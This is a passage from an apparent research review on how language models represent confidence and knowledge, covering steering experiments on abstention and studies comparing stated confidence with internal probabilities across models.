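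These changes were large, about twice the length of the residual stream, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A refusal also differs from low confidence, because a model can answer a question while giving its answer a low probability. When Ferrando and colleagues asked a model whether it was sure it knew a subject, adding the directions shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" only a little. Without the added directions, the model leaned toward "yes" even for unknown subjects.

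Familiarity could mislead a model about a real person in the same way. Two correct facts are enough for a player to count as known, so the "known" direction may be active for someone whose team the model can name but whose birthplace it has never learned. If the model then answers a question about the birthplace, it can only guess. One test would be to compare how often the model declines questions about familiar and unfamiliar subjects, using only questions whose answers it doesn't know.

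The same signal seems to affect recall. In the smaller Gemma model, the attention heads that extract facts about a subject attend more to its name when the subject is known. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention even for known subjects, and adding the "known" direction increased it. Recognition may therefore make a model more likely both to retrieve facts and to answer. The use of stored knowledge would then correlate with confidence even if neither affected the other.

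Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal of uncertainty when a model did answer a question. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B, the activation of a single direction just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.732. The same direction also responds to ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Liu and colleagues' forests, which used PKS from every layer, reached similar AUCs on trivia, but the questions and models differ too much for a close comparison.

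### From confidence to abstention

A model that has internal signals of confidence might use them to decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four phases with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The researchers turned 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a difficult factual dataset, into multiple-choice questions with four options.

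In phase 1, the models had to choose an answer, and Kumaran and colleagues recorded the probability of the chosen option. They corrected these probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a single number before softmax. The best number for GPT-4o was 4.1, so its raw probabilities were far too extreme. With only two options, this correction would turn probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.75 and 0.25. An entropy neuron rescales the scores in much the same way, but by an amount that varies from token to token.

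Phase 2 added a fifth option, to decline. The prompt advised the models to use it if they saw no clearly correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in phase 1, when it could not decline, predicted which questions it would decline. A 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points, and the model was equally likely to answer or decline at 77% confidence.

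However, something besides confidence must also have influenced many of GPT-4o's decisions about which questions to answer. It was right on 63.7% of the questions in phase 1 and on 69.1% of those it chose to answer in phase 2. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.90. If it had declined exactly the questions on which it was least confident, its accuracy on the rest would have been about 94%, assuming that confidence follows bell curves of equal width and that its answers stayed the same.

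Kumaran and colleagues considered two other explanations for abstention that sound like measures of knowledge. One is question difficulty, calculated from how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly in 20 runs with the options in different positions. For GPT-4o, this is close to measuring its knowledge by repeated sampling, yet it predicted abstention much less well than confidence did. The other, which they call knowledge accessibility, is the similarity between the question and summaries of Wikipedia articles, so it describes an outside source rather than what the model has stored. Neither measures how much stored knowledge the model used to answer.

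In phase 3, they changed confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B. They selected 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred answering to declining and 25 on which it only slightly preferred answering. All 50 answers were correct, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. They took the difference between the groups' average internal vectors as a direction, and added it to or subtracted it from the residual stream while the model worked on 500 other questions.

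| Change in layers 30 to 40 | Questions declined | Accuracy on questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest push toward low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| Strongest push toward high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

Without any change, the model declined 28.2% of the questions, so the effect on abstention was large in both directions, even though each change was at most 6% of the length of the residual stream. Accuracy varied much less. With the strongest push toward high confidence, the model answered almost three times as many questions as with the strongest push toward low confidence, and its accuracy on them was only 5.5 points lower.

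Kumaran and colleagues then estimated that 67.1% of the effect came from a shift in confidence and 26.2% from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The first figure is less informative than it seems because the supposed cause is almost the same quantity as the outcome. They define the shift as the rise in the highest probability among the four real options minus the rise in the probability of declining. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it declined exactly when declining had the highest probability.

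The direction could also represent a willingness to answer more than a belief that the answer is right, because the researchers found it by comparing confidence in an answer with confidence in declining. A direction taken from phase 1, where declining was impossible, would avoid this problem. If adding that direction changed abstention as much, the case for confidence as the cause would be stronger.

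In phase 4, the prompt told the models to decline if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o followed both the threshold and its own phase 1 confidence. Leaving aside a small adjustment for difficulty, it was equally likely to answer or decline when

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

A model that followed the instruction perfectly would switch from answering to declining where the threshold equals its confidence. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o switched at a threshold of about 46%, so it often declined questions it should have answered. Gemma mostly didn't follow the prompt's original wording, and the researchers had to test 20 versions to find one that worked well.

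Together, the steering and threshold results are reasonable evidence that confidence affects what a model does, but they don't show where the confidence comes from. Kumaran and colleagues "take confidence representations as already formed", and the phase 3 intervention adds a vector to the residual stream regardless of what the model has recalled. If anything, the experiment shows that an outside intervention can produce confident behaviour without better recall.

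To show that the use of stored knowledge produces confidence, researchers would have to change recall and then measure confidence. Geva and colleagues came close when they blocked attention to the subject. This made the right answer less probable, but the model could have been just as confident in a wrong one. A better experiment would block recall in the same way, record the model's confidence in the answer it gives, and check whether the model declines to answer more often. It would need open-ended questions, because PKS predicts almost nothing when the answer is only an option letter or number.

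### Stated confidence and the model's own probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its answer and asked it to rate the chance of being right in one of ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings correlated with the corrected probabilities at only 0.3 to 0.4. They distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did, but in all four models they helped predict when the model abstained, even after accounting for the probabilities.

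Both measures appear to draw on information that is present before the model answers. A linear probe on Gemma's internal vectors at the last token of the prompt accounted for 58% of the variation in the corrected probabilities and 39% of the variation in the ratings. At the end of the question, before the options, a probe accounted for almost none of the variation in either measure. Confidence in this experiment therefore formed while the model read the options.

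A larger study found an even weaker connection between the two kinds of confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on ten tasks. The models answered each question and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. For the eight tasks with fixed options, the researchers compared this rating with the probability of the chosen option. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, so one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other.

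The correlation was much higher, at 0.48, when they averaged both measures for each combination of task, model and prompt. But instruction-tuned models have higher values on both measures than base models (those without instruction tuning), so combining the two groups creates much of it. The correlation was 0.26 among base models alone and practically zero among instruction-tuned ones. Jeripity Venkata's comparison of famous and obscure subjects has the same problem.

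Zhang and colleagues also compared base and instruction-tuned models question by question:

| Average | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated confidence and probability | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between stated confidence and probability | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| Calibration error of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The difference in correlation could be due to chance, but the difference in calibration error is very unlikely to be. So instruction tuning is associated with less accurate stated confidence, and there is no clear evidence that it brings the ratings closer to the model's own probabilities. Larger base models tended to have higher correlations, but among instruction-tuned models the correlation levelled off or fell as size increased.

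Zhang and colleagues explain much of this by how widely the ratings vary. A model that rates almost every answer 9 or 10 can't express differences between them. More varied ratings correlated more strongly with the probabilities but were also further from them. Suppose the probabilities of three answers are 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98. Ratings equivalent to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would correlate perfectly with them but be off by 0.34 on average. A rating of 0.9 for all three would be off by only 0.04 on average but wouldn't show which answer is the most probable.

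The wording of the prompt can change the models' confidence ratings without changing their probabilities much. Criticism, approval and even irrelevant text raised stated confidence but weakened its correlation with the probabilities. Asking the models to base their ratings on their final-layer probabilities did not significantly help. When the sample ratings in the prompt were all the same, the models' own ratings varied less and the correlation fell. Slightly different sample ratings worked better. Leaving out the request for a rating had no effect on accuracy and little effect on the probabilities.

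Even a weak signal can be useful for combining several answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 nano and took a vote. Accuracy was 73.1% with equal votes and 78.3% when they weighted each vote by the model's rating. This small test of one model shows only that the ratings contain some information about which answers are right.

Most of the ten tasks, such as judging grammar or deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, require little recall. Only MMLU and TriviaQA depend mainly on stored facts. On TriviaQA, where the researchers compared ratings with the spread of meanings among five answers, the correlation was higher than on CoQA. Kumaran and colleagues also found higher correlations with factual questions, although they used other models and asked for the rating after the answer. The figure of 0.135 may therefore be too low for the kind of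 question the hypothesis is about.

Even so, a study that relied on stated confidence alone could easily miss a real link between knowledge use and probability confidence. Suppose PKS had a correlation of 0.5 with answer probability and were connected to the model's confidence ratings only through that probability. With a correlation of 0.135 between the ratings and the probabilities, the correlation between PKS and the ratings would be 0.5 × 0.135, or about 0.07. With a correlation of 0.35 between the ratings and the probabilities, it would be about 0.18.

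### Differences between models

Stated confidence can also depend more on the model than on the answer. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Each model had to match the texts to the writers' ages and genders and rate its own confidence. The 17-year-old's answer is formal and cautious, and several models usually attributed it to an adult.

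The table gives accuracy and average confidence for the version of the prompt that did not include where the texts came from. The correlations also include data from three other versions.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Correlation between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 |
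| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0.015 |

The most accurate model was among the least confident, and the least accurate was the most confident. Across all four versions of the prompt, the models' average confidence ranged from 62% to 88%, while the standard deviation within a model was only 5 to 13 points. Lee concludes that a confidence rating is a better indicator of which model produced it than of whether the answer is right. GPT-5.6 Sol was less confident and more accurate than GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, which suggests that developers can change how confident a model tends to be.

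The task is very narrow, and Lee presents the work as a case study. The models judged the same three texts hundreds of times, so their confidence had little variation between items to reflect. Hundreds of different questions might show much larger differences within each model. Guessing a writer's age depends more on impressions of style than on recalling facts. Lee also had no access to the models' internal probabilities.

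The correlations are also hard to interpret for the weakest models because their accuracy is at chance, and a model that can't do the task has little basis for being more confident in one answer than another. Repeating the comparison on factual questions of varying difficulty would show how much of the variation in stated confidence comes from the model and how much from the question. The safest test of the hypothesis would correlate knowledge use with stated confidence within one model at a time, because differences in how models rate their confidence could otherwise create or hide a relationship.
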